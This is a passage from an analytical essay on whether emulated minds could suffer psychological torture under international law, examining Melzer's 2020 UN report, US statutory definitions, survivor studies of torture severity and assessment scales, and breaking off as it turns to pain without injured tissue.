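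The clause about disrupting the personality is the most promising for a bodiless mind, because it does not mention physical pain. It may also be broader than it first appears. Melzer, in *The Méndez Principles*, reports an argument by David Luban, a law professor at Georgetown University, and Katherine Newell, who worked for the defence in the US military commissions. After studying tens of thousands of pages of declassified government material, they concluded that the CIA's treatment of its most important detainees met the statutory definition, because the interrogators set out to disrupt the prisoners' personalities. A 1963 CIA interrogation manual, known as KUBARK, supports their view, since it describes a prisoner's learned personality traits falling away as he regresses towards an infantile state.

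In *Mental Torture* (2012), Luban and the philosopher Henry Shue had already argued that the definition reflects a "materialist bias", the assumption that physical suffering is more real than mental suffering. The statute defines physical torture by severe pain, whatever its cause and however long the damage lasts, but it defines mental torture by a list of causes and a lasting effect instead of by the suffering itself. A prisoner who is in agony throughout a mock execution but recovers within a week has suffered severe mental pain in any ordinary sense, but the statute does not count it.

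This is persuasive. Breaking a man's fingers would still be torture even if they healed well. Lasting damage is a separate harm from the suffering, and the treaty's definition mentions only the suffering.

The UN Committee against Torture rejected the American interpretation in its 2006 and 2014 reviews of the United States. According to the UN Human Rights Council's 2020 report, the Committee held that psychological torture cannot be limited to prolonged mental harm. The treaty's text supports this position, because Article 1 sets no minimum duration for physical or mental suffering.

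The best defence of the definition is that criminal law has to give people fair warning. When the Senate considered the treaty in 1990, a Justice Department official testified that the treaty's definition was too vague to use in American criminal law, especially for purely mental suffering. Almost any police interrogation is distressing, and a detective who lies to a suspect about the evidence needs to know whether he is risking a charge of torture. He can learn more from a list of prohibited methods than from the word "severe". A psychiatrist can also examine prolonged harm, so requiring it means that a conviction does not depend entirely on the victim's account of how he felt.

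The argument is fairly good for the list of causes but weak for the requirement of prolonged harm. An interrogator who stages a mock execution knows he is threatening a man with death, but he cannot know whether the man will still be ill in six months. The requirement gives him less warning because it makes his liability depend on how well his victim recovers. A court could treat lasting illness as evidence of severe suffering without requiring it. The statute also leaves "severe" undefined for physical pain, so Congress evidently thought juries could apply the word without a definition.

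The need for certainty does not change what the treaty requires either. A state can give its officials a precise list and still leave room for serious cases that nobody anticipated, as the treaty does with its open list of purposes. If a closed list omits some acts of torture, the state has failed in its duty under Article 4 to make all acts of torture crimes.

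## What did the 2020 UN report on psychological torture say about severity?

A treaty with an open definition of torture leaves judges to decide when mental suffering is severe enough. In his 2020 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Nils Melzer, the UN Special Rapporteur on torture from 2016 to 2022, advised judges to consider everything about the victim and the treatment, including the torturer's purpose. He also argued that serious damage to a person's mind can count as severe "mental suffering" even if the victim feels nothing. This argument could help an emulated mind if a court doubted that it had feelings, but it is hard to reconcile with the wording of the Convention Against Torture.

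### A definition based on method

Melzer defined psychological torture as purposefully inflicting severe mental suffering by means that do not involve severe physical pain or suffering. He defined physical torture as purposefully inflicting severe physical pain or suffering, whether or not the victim also suffers mentally.

The report distinguishes physical from psychological torture by whether the torturer uses severe physical pain or suffering to affect the victim's mind, not by whether anyone touched the victim or left a mark. If officers threaten a man with rape unless he holds a stress position for hours, and the pain becomes severe, Melzer would class this as physical torture even though nobody touched the man and he has no bruises. He would do the same with noise or sleep deprivation that causes severe physical suffering. Much of what people call psychological torture, including the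 wall-standing in Northern Ireland, therefore counts at least partly as physical torture.

A mind with no body could suffer only psychological torture in this sense. If it had a simulated body that hurt, lawyers could argue about whether the pain was physical, but the answer would matter little because Melzer did not think either kind was legally worse.

### Severity in the light of the purpose

Melzer kept the word "severe" in his definition and set two rough limits on it. The suffering need not match the pain of organ failure, the standard in the withdrawn American memorandum of 2002. But "mere inconvenience or discomfort" is not torture if it clearly could not achieve any of the purposes listed in Article 1.

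Between these limits, the report treats severity as a judgement on all the facts. Most of the relevant factors are ones the European Court of Human Rights also uses, such as the victim's age and health and how long the treatment lasted. Melzer added the victim's motivation and resilience, and said that judges should weigh everything in light of the treatment's specific purpose. In his example, officers threaten someone with a night in detention and verbally abuse him. That may be severe enough to coerce a child, but may have little effect on an adult and even less on a hardened offender.

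In the same paragraph, Melzer agreed with Manfred Nowak that purpose, intention and powerlessness, rather than the intensity of the suffering, distinguish torture from other ill-treatment. But when he discussed combinations of methods, he required suffering "of sufficient severity to achieve the desired torturous purpose".

These statements are in tension, though one can partly reconcile them. Torture and the worst inhuman treatment could both require severe suffering, and purpose could then separate the two. But Melzer also wrote that the purposeful infliction of mental harm "below the threshold of torture" would almost always be other ill-treatment. In such a case the perpetrator already has the intention and the purpose, so if the victim is also powerless, the intensity of the harm decides whether the act is torture. In a later article on interrogation, Melzer and his co-author likewise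 described combined techniques as pushing treatment past the "severity" threshold. His position would be more consistent if he had said that intensity does not always separate torture from other ill-treatment.

Measuring severity by purpose also causes problems. Taken literally, the test would mean that a prisoner who endured a week of mock executions without talking had not suffered severely, because his captors failed. Melzer's remark about discomfort "clearly incapable" of achieving a purpose suggests a more sensible test, based on whether suffering of that kind could break someone in the prisoner's position. But a nervous witness might give up a trivial secret after one unpleasant hour, which nobody would call severe suffering. The test is also little help with punishment, where the suffering is itself the aim and there is no further result to look for.

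The test is attractive for emulated minds because a confession is easy to observe. If a determined person's emulation gave in after days of threats, that would be some evidence of how badly it had suffered. But a confession that officers obtained by painlessly editing the software would be no evidence of suffering.

### Six needs, and what happens when captors attack several at once

Physical torture works on the mind through the body. According to the UN Human Rights Council's report, psychological torture directly attacks basic psychological needs, and Melzer grouped the common methods under six of them:

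- security, which torturers attack with threats, mock executions, a prisoner's phobias or confinement in a box;
- self-determination, which they attack by controlling every detail of his life, through erratic schedules, contradictory rules and choices that make him take part in his own torture;
- dignity and identity, which they attack through constant surveillance, sexual humiliation and public shaming;
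- environmental orientation, the need to sense and make sense of one's surroundings, which they attack by cutting off the senses or flooding them;
- social and emotional rapport, which they attack by isolating him, or by winning his trust and then betraying it;
- communal trust, the need to rely on the community and its laws, which they attack through arbitrary detention or persecution that no court will stop.

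Melzer did not present this list as complete or authoritative, and it does not specify how severe each method must be to count as torture. He usually wrote that a method "may" or "can" amount to torture. He disagreed with the common view that humiliation automatically belongs in the category of degrading treatment, because systematic attacks on a person's dignity can cause severe shame, self-hatred and suicidal feelings. He also wrote that an enforced disappearance can be torture of the relatives as well as of the missing person. The European Court has recognised the relatives' suffering as inhuman treatment, but not as torture.

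His view of uncooperative witnesses is more doubtful. He wrote that a court may punish a witness who refuses to testify with a fixed fine or prison term, but that open-ended detention combined with mounting fines is psychological torture even if national law allows it. He cited his 2019 letter to the United States about Chelsea Manning. He argued that such measures are not "lawful sanctions" and so fall outside the exception in Article 1. That may be right, but they are torture only if the witness suffers severely, which he did not show in that passage.

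None of the six needs obviously requires a body, although some of the methods do, such as forced nudity or covering a prisoner's ears. A faithful emulation of a human mind would presumably have the same needs as the person it copied.

Torturers almost always combine methods. Melzer called a combination that is severe as a whole a "torturous environment" (this report uses "torturing environment"). He thought it better to assess the whole than to ask which part crosses the severity threshold. He quoted the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held in *Krnojelac* (2002) that torture can result from several acts which "taken individually and out of context, may seem harmless". A public insult, for example, is normally not torture, but it might contribute to torture if a state also detained the victim arbitrarily, watched him constantly, threatened him and denied him any remedy. Whether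 the treatment amounts to torture may even depend on the victim's weaknesses or on outside pressures that the torturer does not control.

Suppose the officers holding an emulated mind hide the time from it, give it contradictory instructions, lie to it about its family and never leave it alone. A judge who considered each measure separately might find it unpleasant but minor. Following Melzer, the judge would assess how severe the measures were together, without lowering the amount of suffering that torture requires.

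### Torture through computers

Melzer also explored what he called cybertorture, the use of information and communication technology for torture. He described this part of the report as preliminary. Such technology can assist physical torture, as when a guard operates a stun belt by remote control. It can also cause mental suffering directly, through threats, surveillance and public shaming, or by deleting or manipulating information.

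Melzer argued that people whom a state systematically watches and harasses online often cannot defend themselves or escape, even if they are at home and can close their laptops. In that respect, their position can be comparable to physical custody. He added that not knowing who is responsible can make them feel more helpless, much as being hooded does during an interrogation.

Melzer relied on research that links cyberbullying to anxiety, depression and a higher risk of suicide. He reasoned that harassment by a government could be much worse and could "arguably" cause severe mental suffering. This inference is plausible but indirect, because a higher risk across a group of bullied people, many of them young, does not establish how much a particular target of a government suffers. In *43rd session of the Human Rights Council Item 3* (2020), the World Organisation Against Torture (OMCT) welcomed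 the idea of torturing environments and asked Melzer whether it covers state campaigns against human rights defenders, including online campaigns.

Melzer was thinking of people attacked through a computer. An emulated mind would be running on the computer, so if its captors controlled the machine, the objection that a victim can escape by closing the laptop would not apply.

### Can there be severe "mental suffering" that nobody feels?

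In paragraphs 31 to 33 of the UN Human Rights Council report, Melzer argued that mental torture does not always require the victim to feel anything. He wrote that "mental suffering" refers primarily to what a person experiences, but that where there is no such experience, "objectively inflicted mental harm alone" can reach the torture threshold. By "mental harm" he meant damage to someone's identity, capacities or autonomy.

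Melzer began with treaties that seem to cover painless abuse. The clearest is the *Inter-American Convention to Prevent and Punish Torture*, the Organization of American States treaty that the judges quoted in *Maritza Urrutia v Guatemala* (2003). It covers methods meant to obliterate a victim's personality, even if they cause no pain. He also pointed to Article 7 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, under which Miguel Angel Estrella brought his complaint. Article 7 forbids medical or scientific experiments on people without their free consent, and such experiments can be painless. Melzer's last example was the clause in the US definition about disrupting the senses or the personality. When the UN Committee against Torture rejected that definition, it did not clarify whether such disruption could be torture if the victim felt no suffering.

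Melzer also wrote that advances in drugs, neurotechnology and artificial intelligence may one day allow torturers to seriously harm a person while suppressing the experience of suffering. In his example, someone profoundly disrupts a victim's identity, capacities or autonomy, and uses drugs or hypnosis to remove the victim's "subjective experience or recollection" of suffering. States must interpret treaties in good faith and in the light of their purpose, so he argued that torturers should not escape an absolute ban by suppressing the suffering they cause, as this would defeat the ban's purpose. He also drew on earlier Rapporteurs, who had said that intrusive and irreversible medical treatment may be torture or other ill-treatment if it has no therapeutic purpose and the patient has not consented.

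The wording of Article 1 of the Convention Against Torture counts against Melzer's reading, because it requires "severe pain or suffering, whether physical or mental". In ordinary English, pain and mental suffering are things a person feels. A person can also "suffer" a loss without noticing it, so Melzer's reading is possible, but the article places suffering next to pain and calls both severe, which makes a felt experience the more natural meaning. The last section criticised the American definition for replacing suffering with prolonged harm, because the treaty mentions only suffering. The same criticism applies to Melzer, though less strongly, because he would accept harm as an alternative to suffering rather than require it in every case.

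The regional treaty is weaker support than it first appears. The sentence about painless methods begins "Torture shall also be understood to be", which suggests that its drafters did not think the preceding words about pain or suffering covered such methods, though they may only have wanted to remove doubt. The OAS's record dates the treaty's adoption to December 1985, a year after the UN treaty, which has no such sentence. The regional treaty also binds only the states that join it, and the record lists no signature or ratification by the Bahamas, Barbados or Belize. Article 1 of the UN treaty expressly allows wider definitions in other instruments, so the regional rule can be valid in the Americas without changing what the UN treaty means elsewhere.

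The ban on experiments in Article 7 of the Covenant also doesn't establish that a painless experiment can be torture. The article forbids both torture and other ill-treatment, and Melzer acknowledged that it doesn't specify which category experiments fall into. A painless experiment could therefore violate the article as cruel or degrading treatment.

His argument about suppressed suffering is stronger, but it combines two different cases. Suppose interrogators terrify a prisoner for six hours and then give him a drug that erases his memory of it. He still suffered, and Article 1 does not require him to remember it. If the suffering was severe, this can be called torture without a new theory of harm.

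Suppose instead that the interrogators first give him a different drug, which keeps him calm while they destroy his ability to refuse any order. He never suffers, then or later. Only this case requires Melzer's extension, and people may condemn it as torture partly because they are imagining the first case. A victim who later discovered what had happened to him, or struggled with the damage, might well suffer severely, and the interrogators could have foreseen that. The extension therefore matters only when the suppression of suffering is complete and permanent.

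Melzer's best argument in this second case is that the interrogators have achieved everything a torturer wants. They have overpowered someone in their custody and taken away his will. If this counted as a lesser wrong, they would benefit from having used a painless technique. But a treaty's purpose helps a court choose between meanings that its words allow, and it is doubtful that "suffering" can include a painless loss of will. The prisoner would still have some protection, because painlessly destroying his mind would almost certainly count as other ill-treatment. A criminal court would also hesitate to convict an interrogator of torture on such a strained reading. Extending Article 1 to this case looks more like a good proposal for reform than a settled interpretation of the present wording.

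Melzer gave no scale for deciding when harm without suffering is severe, apart from the word "profound". In an emulated mind, such harm might be easier to measure than feelings, since experts could compare the mind's memory and judgement with those of a copy saved beforehand. But Melzer was considering a person who would have suffered if nobody had interfered. A court that doubted whether an emulated mind could feel anything would probably also doubt whether it was a person whom anyone could harm in the relevant sense.

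The UN Human Rights Council's report does not discuss emulated minds, so applying Melzer's test to a software victim goes further than the report does. Melzer named artificial intelligence, robotics and neurotechnology among the reasons why the interpretation of the ban should evolve, but he was concerned with how people might use them on human beings.

### How much authority does the report have?

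A Special Rapporteur cannot amend a treaty or issue a binding ruling. Melzer called his definitions "working definitions" and recommended that states adopt them. The UN's manual for such experts, quoted in the UN Human Rights Council's 2022 review, describes studies like his as contributions to knowledge that can inform new laws and policies. Juan Méndez's 2011 report on solitary confinement, for example, helped shape the UN's minimum rules for prisoners. Some of the 2020 report's claims have more legal support than others. The Committee against Torture had already held that mental suffering can be torture without physical pain, but the view that harm without suffering can be torture was Melzer's own.

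States received the report politely when he presented it in Geneva in February 2020. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Starts Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on Torture* (2020) records that speakers thought it was an important contribution to a holistic understanding of torture. They affirmed that there was no difference between physical and mental torture, wanted national laws to define psychological torture, and called cybertorture an emerging concern. The overview of the debate does not mention the idea of harm without suffering.

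In June 2021, Melzer sent all 193 UN member states a questionnaire to find out whether they had used eight of his reports. Only seven answered. According to the UN Human Rights Council's review, one considered the report on psychological torture relevant, mainly for research and raising awareness, and another replied that its penal code already covered mental suffering. Melzer invited every state to an online meeting that November. Twenty attended, but only Denmark and Guatemala spoke. The others kept their microphones and cameras off even when he asked whether they would like a searchable database of the reports, and he had to end the meeting early.

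Only seven of the 193 states answered the questionnaire, so Melzer went too far in concluding that 192 states did not appear to regard the report on psychological torture as relevant to them. A government may ignore a UN questionnaire because it is short of staff, or because it dislikes one of the other seven reports covered. Melzer himself wrote that he had too little information for detailed conclusions about the impact of his reports. The replies do show that hardly any state could point to a use it had made of the report on psychological torture. A lawyer could not cite the other states' silence as evidence that they accept his reading of "mental suffering".

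### Later work on harm and neurotechnology

Melzer had relied on the work of Perez-Sales, who helped develop the concept of a torturing environment. Perez-Sales took up the same problem in *Coercion without contact*, a 2026 editorial for *Torture Journal*. He argued that when coercion works through technology, the threshold question is often more about harm than immediate pain. By harm he meant a gradual reordering of a person's agency, identity, relationships and conditions of life. He reasoned that if torture means coercing people and breaking their will, then painless neurotechnology that does this may be torture or other ill-treatment.

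That "if" is important, because the UN treaty's definition mentions suffering as well as coercion. Perez-Sales wrote that the requirement of severe suffering "remains relevant but requires reorientation", since the suffering may be chronic and invisible to a doctor. Most of his examples are victims' feelings, such as constant fear, shame, or the sense of having betrayed themselves. They support a broader search for suffering more than they support Melzer's claim that a court can do without it.

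The editorial also includes a set of criteria for judging such cases. The core criteria are how severe and lasting the suffering or harm is, and whether someone caused it deliberately and for a purpose. Other factors can make matters worse:

- the perpetrators have much more power than the victim;
- the method is secret or easy to deny;
- the damage is permanent, or the victim has little chance of redress;
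- the practice affects a whole community.

Perez-Sales wrote that no fixed threshold separates permissible coercion from other ill-treatment, or other ill-treatment from torture, and that no single criterion is decisive. This approach is sensible for someone documenting abuse, but a court applying Article 1 cannot be so flexible. If the suffering is not severe or the official had no relevant purpose, the act does not meet the definition, however many aggravating factors there are. Perez-Sales also treated the imbalance of power as an aggravating factor, whereas Melzer considers powerlessness a defining condition of torture.

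His caution about evidence would apply strongly to an emulated mind. Technological coercion is often invisible, and he warned that a victim's account alone cannot distinguish it from other causes of distress. He recommended gathering independent evidence of the method used and comparing many cases. A court hearing the first complaint from an emulated mind might obtain logs of what the officers did to the mind, but the court would have no earlier cases for comparison.

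Andrew (2025) was more cautious about the technology in *Neurotechnologies and the Prevention of Torture*, a short brief for the Geneva Academy, a centre for international humanitarian and human rights law. He wrote that brain scans might one day help to document a victim's psychological trauma, and that brain stimulation could in theory inflict suffering or force a confession without leaving physical evidence. But neural signals are currently hard to interpret reliably, and some devices require surgery. Andrew quoted the treaty's words about severe pain or suffering and suggested that the law may need clarification on psychological harm caused by neurotechnology, but he did not propose an answer. The views in the brief are his own, not the Academy's.

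## How severe is mental torture in human victims?

Survivors of captivity in the former Yugoslavia rated mock executions as distressing as electric shocks, and isolation as distressing as beatings. These ratings are some of the most direct evidence that mental suffering can be as bad as the suffering from physical torture. But they don't establish where the legal threshold for "severe" suffering lies. The survivors were also recalling events from years before, and most had endured both kinds of treatment.

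### What 279 survivors remembered

In *Torture vs Other Cruel, Inhuman, and Degrading Treatment*, Başoğlu, Livanou and Crnobarić (2007) tested the view, which they attributed to American government lawyers, that isolation, hooding, forced standing and humiliation are not torture because they do not cause severe physical pain. They used interviews that psychiatrists and psychologists conducted with 279 torture survivors in Belgrade, Rijeka, Sarajevo and Banja Luka between 2000 and 2002.

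Most of the survivors were men. On average, the survivors had last been tortured eight years earlier. Interviewers went through a list of 46 torture methods and related hardships. Survivors rated each one they had experienced for distress, from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme), and for loss of control, from 0 (completely in control) to 4 (entirely helpless). When rating loss of control, they took into account anything they had been able to do or think to make the experience more bearable.

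| Method | Survivors who reported it | Average distress (0–4) | Average loss of control (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shocks | 23 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Mock execution | 86 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Witnessing the torture of someone close | 81 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Beating | 245 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Isolation | 91 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Threats of death | 252 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Sleep deprivation | 194 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Mockery and humiliation | 257 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
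| Loud music | 89 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

Average distress ranged from 3.2 to 3.8 for the physical methods, and 16 of the 33 other methods fell in the same range. The survivors rated some methods lower, such as hunger (2.7) and lack of privacy (2.6), but their ratings do not clearly separate physical methods from the rest.

One reason to be careful with these numbers is that they rely on survivors' memories. Başoğlu and colleagues thought faulty memory was unlikely to invalidate the numbers, partly because the survivors' overall ratings agreed with their ratings of individual methods. But both sets of ratings came from the same memories, so they could agree even if the memories were distorted.

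The survivors had also experienced an average of 19 items on the list, so the rating of 3.5 is for isolation combined with everything else that happened in a wartime prison. Isolation alone might have scored lower. A prisoner whose guards beat him every day, for example, may find isolation terrifying because he is waiting for the next beating.

Another problem is that the scale stops at 4, so two methods that both score close to the maximum could still differ greatly in how much they hurt. The interviewers also defined distress as fear, anxiety, discomfort or any other distressing emotion, so the ratings may miss some of the physical pain. The ratings are good evidence that mental suffering can be extreme, but weaker evidence that it equals the combined pain and fear of physical torture.

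The sample leaves out some of the worst-affected victims. The researchers could not interview anyone who had died, and they excluded people with a history of psychotic illness, which would rule out anyone made psychotic by captivity.

### Lasting illness and the feeling of helplessness

Başoğlu and colleagues also compared rates of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people relive a terrifying event, avoid reminders of it and remain constantly on edge. They excluded 49 survivors whose worst memory was of another wartime event and divided the remaining 230 into three groups. At the time of the interview, 45% of the 20 who reported no physical torture had PTSD, compared with 43% of the 44 whose only physical torture was beating and 60% of the 166 who had suffered other physical methods, usually as well as beating.

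These differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that physical torture had added nothing to the long-term psychological damage, but the data are too limited to support that. With only 20 people in the first group, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds. After adjusting for age, sex, education and the survivors' own ratings, the researchers estimated that each step up from one group to the next raised the odds of PTSD by 41%. The margin of error ranged from an 11% decrease to a 125% increase, so physical torture may have had no effect or a large one.

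The 20 people in the first group had not suffered purely mental torture either. The researchers counted forced standing, rope bondage, extreme cold and lack of sleep as non-physical, although all of these act on the body. Researchers disagree about how to distinguish mental from physical torture. The handbook chapter *Psychological torture* (2022) lists some definitions based on what the torturer is trying to break and others based on his method.

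Helplessness predicted illness better. Each additional point on the survivors' overall rating of lost control raised the odds of PTSD by about 70%, and here the margin of error excluded zero. Başoğlu and colleagues argued that threats, humiliation and beatings all do harm by frightening a prisoner while leaving him no control over what happens to him. This would explain why a blindfold makes a beating worse, since the prisoner cannot see the blows coming. It might also explain part of the harm of humiliation, because a prisoner who is furious with his guards usually cannot act on his anger.

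The interviews alone cannot prove this theory, since people who are still ill may remember being more helpless than they were. But the researchers also cited animal experiments, which give the theory some support that does not depend on anyone's memory. Restraining an animal makes uncontrollable stress more harmful, and letting it attack something can greatly reduce the effect. The theory also gives a psychological reason for treating the victim's powerlessness as important, as Manfred Nowak did on legal grounds.

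Başoğlu (2009), in *A multivariate contextual analysis of torture and other cruel, inhuman, and degrading treatments*, extended the work to 432 survivors from Turkey and the countries of the former Yugoslavia, using the same kind of 46-item list to look for methods that tended to occur together. Survivors' ratings of the severity of their torture were related to the cruel, inhuman and degrading treatments, but not to physical torture. Those treatments raised the risk of PTSD by 71%, while physical torture had no significant relationship with it. The 2009 sample may well include many of the earlier study's participants, in which case the results do not independently confirm the earlier findings. Several of the factors he linked to PTSD also involved the body, such as sexual torture, forced stress positions and extreme temperatures.

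### Do other studies agree?

*The Mental Health Effects of Torture Trauma and Its Severity* (Kira, Ashby and colleagues, 2013) only partly supports Başoğlu's result. The study analysed the records of 326 adult refugees from 30 countries who had come to a centre for torture survivors in the American Midwest. Torture as a whole was not significantly associated with PTSD, but sexual torture and having to witness violence against others were. The second of these is a mental method, which is where the two studies agree. However, 126 of the 326 were close relatives of torture victims, not direct victims, which makes the two samples hard to compare.

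Kira and colleagues also found that torture and its severity did predict a broader set of symptoms, including depression, dissociation (feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings), memory problems and suicidal thoughts. They suggested that some people suppress memories too painful to relive, which would lower their scores on a PTSD test. If this speculation is right, researchers who look only for PTSD will underestimate the damage in some of the worst cases.

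Earlier studies have had mixed results. Hooberman, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2007) found no link between witnessing torture and PTSD, anxiety or depression, and rape was the only type of torture they could link to these conditions. Rasmussen and colleagues (2007) found that chronic injuries explained part of the connection between torture and PTSD, which suggests that physical damage matters. Punamäki and colleagues (2010), however, found a higher risk of poor health among former prisoners who had suffered psychological torture. Across the 181 surveys from 40 countries that Steel, Chey and colleagues (2009) combined, PTSD rates ranged from 0 to 99%.

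Such a wide range makes PTSD a poor measure of how badly someone suffered at the time. In an earlier study by Başoğlu's group, 67% of political activists never developed PTSD, despite an average of 291 exposures to torture. Many had prepared themselves mentally, and the more resilient ones also reported less distress during torture, but the absence of PTSD does not mean they were not tortured. Başoğlu and colleagues used this result to criticise the American requirement of "prolonged mental harm". Their criticism is right, but it also weakens part of their own case, because if someone can suffer terribly without developing PTSD, similar rates of PTSD are weak evidence that two groups suffered equally.

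The distress ratings are therefore more useful to a court than the diagnoses, despite their faults. But they do not justify the study's conclusion that the evidence does not support distinguishing torture from other ill-treatment. The study included only torture survivors. It had no comparison group of people whose treatment a court would call inhuman but not torture, so it could not show that such people suffer just as much.

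### Isolation and sensory deprivation

Isolation scored as high as beating in the 2007 study, and 87% of those who had experienced it called it fairly or extremely distressing. Başoğlu's 2009 analysis also linked isolation to PTSD. Neither result shows how quickly the distress begins.

The Northern Ireland interrogations are more informative about speed. An official British inquiry under Lord Parker examined the five techniques in 1972. *Reassessment of the Ireland v. the United Kingdom ECtHR case* (Stefanovska, 2019) reports that a group of medical specialists told the inquiry that sensory deprivation is one way of inducing "an artificial psychosis or episode of insanity", and that mental distress may continue for months or years. Lord Gardiner, one of the inquiry's three members, wrote that the techniques were known to cause unbearable anxiety, panic attacks and nightmares.

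The fourteen men each spent between 9 and 43.5 hours at the wall. Their acute psychiatric symptoms appeared during the interrogations, so within days at most. But the police used all five techniques together, so nobody can say how much sensory deprivation contributed to the symptoms.

Fear can begin much sooner. Başoğlu and colleagues cited research in which about 20% of suspects in ordinary police interrogations became abnormally anxious because they did not know what would happen and could not control their surroundings. This falls short of torture, but it shows that being in custody is enough to distress some people badly. The research behind the 15-day limit on solitary confinement concerns when the damage may become irreversible, so a prisoner could suffer severely long before then.

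In experiments with volunteers, a researcher can remove light, sound or company while leaving everything else unchanged. But a volunteer has agreed to take part, knows roughly when the experiment will end and can ask to leave. He also has no reason to think that the researchers want to hurt him. If helplessness causes much of the harm in captivity, these experiments leave out a main cause of that harm.

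Volunteers can still provide evidence that deprivation is powerful, for example if they panic after a few hours in a dark, silent room even though they can walk out. But a volunteer's staying calm for a day is very little evidence of how the same room would affect a prisoner who doesn't know whether he will ever be let out.

### A scale for torturing environments

The survivors in Başoğlu's studies rated one method at a time, although torturers usually combine methods. Pérez-Sales designed the Torturing Environment Scale to describe how methods are combined. He and his colleagues tested it on survivors of police detention in the Basque Country (Pérez-Sales, González-Rubio and colleagues, 2021, *Beyond torture checklists*).

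The main part of the scale has 44 items in eight blocks, grouped by what the treatment attacks, and each block receives a score from 0 to 16:

- the prisoner's surroundings, such as his sleep, sense of time and basic bodily functions;
- his sense of safety, through threats, phobias or near-death experiences;
- his body, through pain;
- his life or physical integrity, through extreme pain, mutilation or brain damage;
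- his sexual integrity;
- his attachments to other people;
- his identity, through guilt, shame or violations of his moral principles;
- his control over what he says, through coercive or deceptive interrogation.

The rest of the scale covers the relationship between torturer and victim, the legal elements of the UN definition, and any medical or psychological findings. For an emulated mind, an expert would have to leave out or rewrite some items, such as those about beatings and bodily functions. The blocks on threats, attachment, identity and interrogation would need much less change.

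The researchers used official records to find a random sample of 201 survivors. The police had typically held them for four days without access to a lawyer or their families. Trained experts interviewed the survivors and filled in the scale. To validate the scale, the researchers checked whether it detected the differences they expected between groups, and it mostly did. Men scored higher for pain, women scored higher for attacks on sexual integrity and identity, and people detained by the Civil Guard, a militarised police force, had faced more threats and pain than those detained by the other forces. The expected shift from physical to psychological methods over the decades was less clear.

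This is a reasonable first test, but not a demanding one. The researchers drew their hypotheses from a pilot study of 45 Basque survivors and then enlarged that sample to about 200, so they seem to have tested the scale partly on the same people. They also measured how closely the items within each block varied together, on an index with a maximum of 1. The results ranged from 0.44 to 0.72. The fear block had the lowest, which is unfortunate here because fear is central to most cases of purely mental torture.

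Even when a score is high, a judge still has to decide whether the legal elements of torture are present, and the expert records those elements separately. Pérez-Sales and colleagues set no score at which ill-treatment becomes torture, and on their account a deliberately created torturing environment can lead to either ill-treatment or torture. They also wrote that the scale is "by no means a measure of the suffering of persons" and that nobody should use it to compare victims. Someone with a score of 12 for threats has not necessarily suffered more than someone with a score of 8.

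The scale gives a court an organised description of what the captors did and which parts of a person they attacked. It can also be used outside interrogations. In *Refugee Camps as Torturing Environments* (2022), Pérez-Sales and other colleagues applied it to a refugee camp. The description could help a judge assess the measures together, as Melzer recommended, but the judge would still have to estimate the suffering, which people are not very good at.

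### Judging pain that one does not feel

Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein (2011), in *What Constitutes Torture?*, ran four experiments on how people judge interrogation techniques. Some participants first experienced a very mild version of a technique. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crossing the Line* describes the set-ups. To imitate solitary confinement, the researchers had other players exclude a participant from an online ball-tossing game. To study sleep deprivation, they used people in a three-hour evening class. To imitate a freezing cell, they had participants keep one arm in a bucket of ice water, while a comparison group used room-temperature water. The participants then judged how painful the real technique was and whether it was ethical.

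Those who were feeling the mild version judged the real technique more painful and less acceptable, and they were more likely to call it torture. This alone does not show which group was right, since people with an arm in ice water might exaggerate. From the fourth experiment, the researchers concluded that the people who felt no pain were underestimating the pain. Ten minutes after taking their arms out of the ice water, however, participants judged extreme cold much as the comparison group did.

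The researchers call this an empathy gap. In a separate article, McDonnell, Nordgren and Loewenstein argue that it makes the legal idea of torture too narrow, because people rarely evaluate interrogation tactics while cold, frightened or in pain. Being left out of a game is much milder than solitary confinement, and the experiments did not reproduce a trial, where a judge may hear the victim's account and read medical reports. They show that a comfortable observer is likely to underestimate suffering, but not how large the error would be in court.

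Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice may have made this error in 1978, when he doubted that several of the five techniques would make most people suffer at all. In Başoğlu's first study, 81% of the survivors who had been deprived of sleep found it fairly or extremely distressing, as did 84% of those who had been blindfolded and 76% of those who had been forced to stand. These survivors had endured many other things at the same time, but so had the fourteen men in Northern Ireland.

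Judges sometimes have to imagine how much a victim suffered, as the Grand Chamber did in *Selmouni v France* (1999) when it asked how the threats and humiliation would have affected anyone. If people tend to underestimate pain when they imagine it, a judge who finds that the suffering was severe can be fairly confident, but one who finds that the treatment was not so bad should be much less confident and should look for evidence from people who have been through something similar.

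Loewenstein advises defining torture "very liberally, very inclusively" to compensate for people's tendency to underestimate pain. That may be sensible for a legislature, but a criminal court can convict an interrogator only if it finds that this particular victim suffered severely. Survivors' ratings and expert testimony are a better remedy because they correct the judge's understanding of the treatment without lowering the standard of proof. In the first case about an emulated mind, there would be no ratings from earlier emulated victims, so the court would have to rely on ratings from human survivors. That would be fair only if the emulation had preserved whatever made those experiences so distressing for people with bodies.

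## Can a mind without a body suffer severely?

If an emulated mind is conscious, lacking a biological body would probably not stop it from suffering severely. Amputees can feel pain in limbs they have lost, and doctors can cause pain by stimulating the brain directly, so the human brain can produce pain without any injury to the body. A more serious doubt is whether software can feel anything. Some scientists tie all feeling to the regulation of a living body, and some philosophers deny that running the right program could produce any experience.

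### With a simulated body and without one

An emulated mind could have a simulated body. If someone burned its simulated hand, the software would calculate the signals that nerves in a real hand would send and pass them to the emulated brain. That brain would then have the same pattern of activity as the brain of a human who had burned his hand. In an article on the ethics of building brains in computers, Gizmodo assumed that any emulated brain will need an emulated body in a simulated environment.

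But an emulation's captors could also cut it off from all bodily signals. It might still communicate by text, or through a camera and microphone, but it would have no heartbeat, breath, stomach or muscles, not even simulated ones. Its captors could not burn its hand, but they could still threaten it or lie to it about its family. If they understood the software well enough, they could also switch on the brain activity that normally goes with pain.

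If an emulated mind has a simulated body, the main doubt is whether simulated signals can really hurt. If it has no body at all, it is also unclear whether it could still feel fear and grief without the racing heart and tight stomach that accompany them in people.

### Pain without injured tissue

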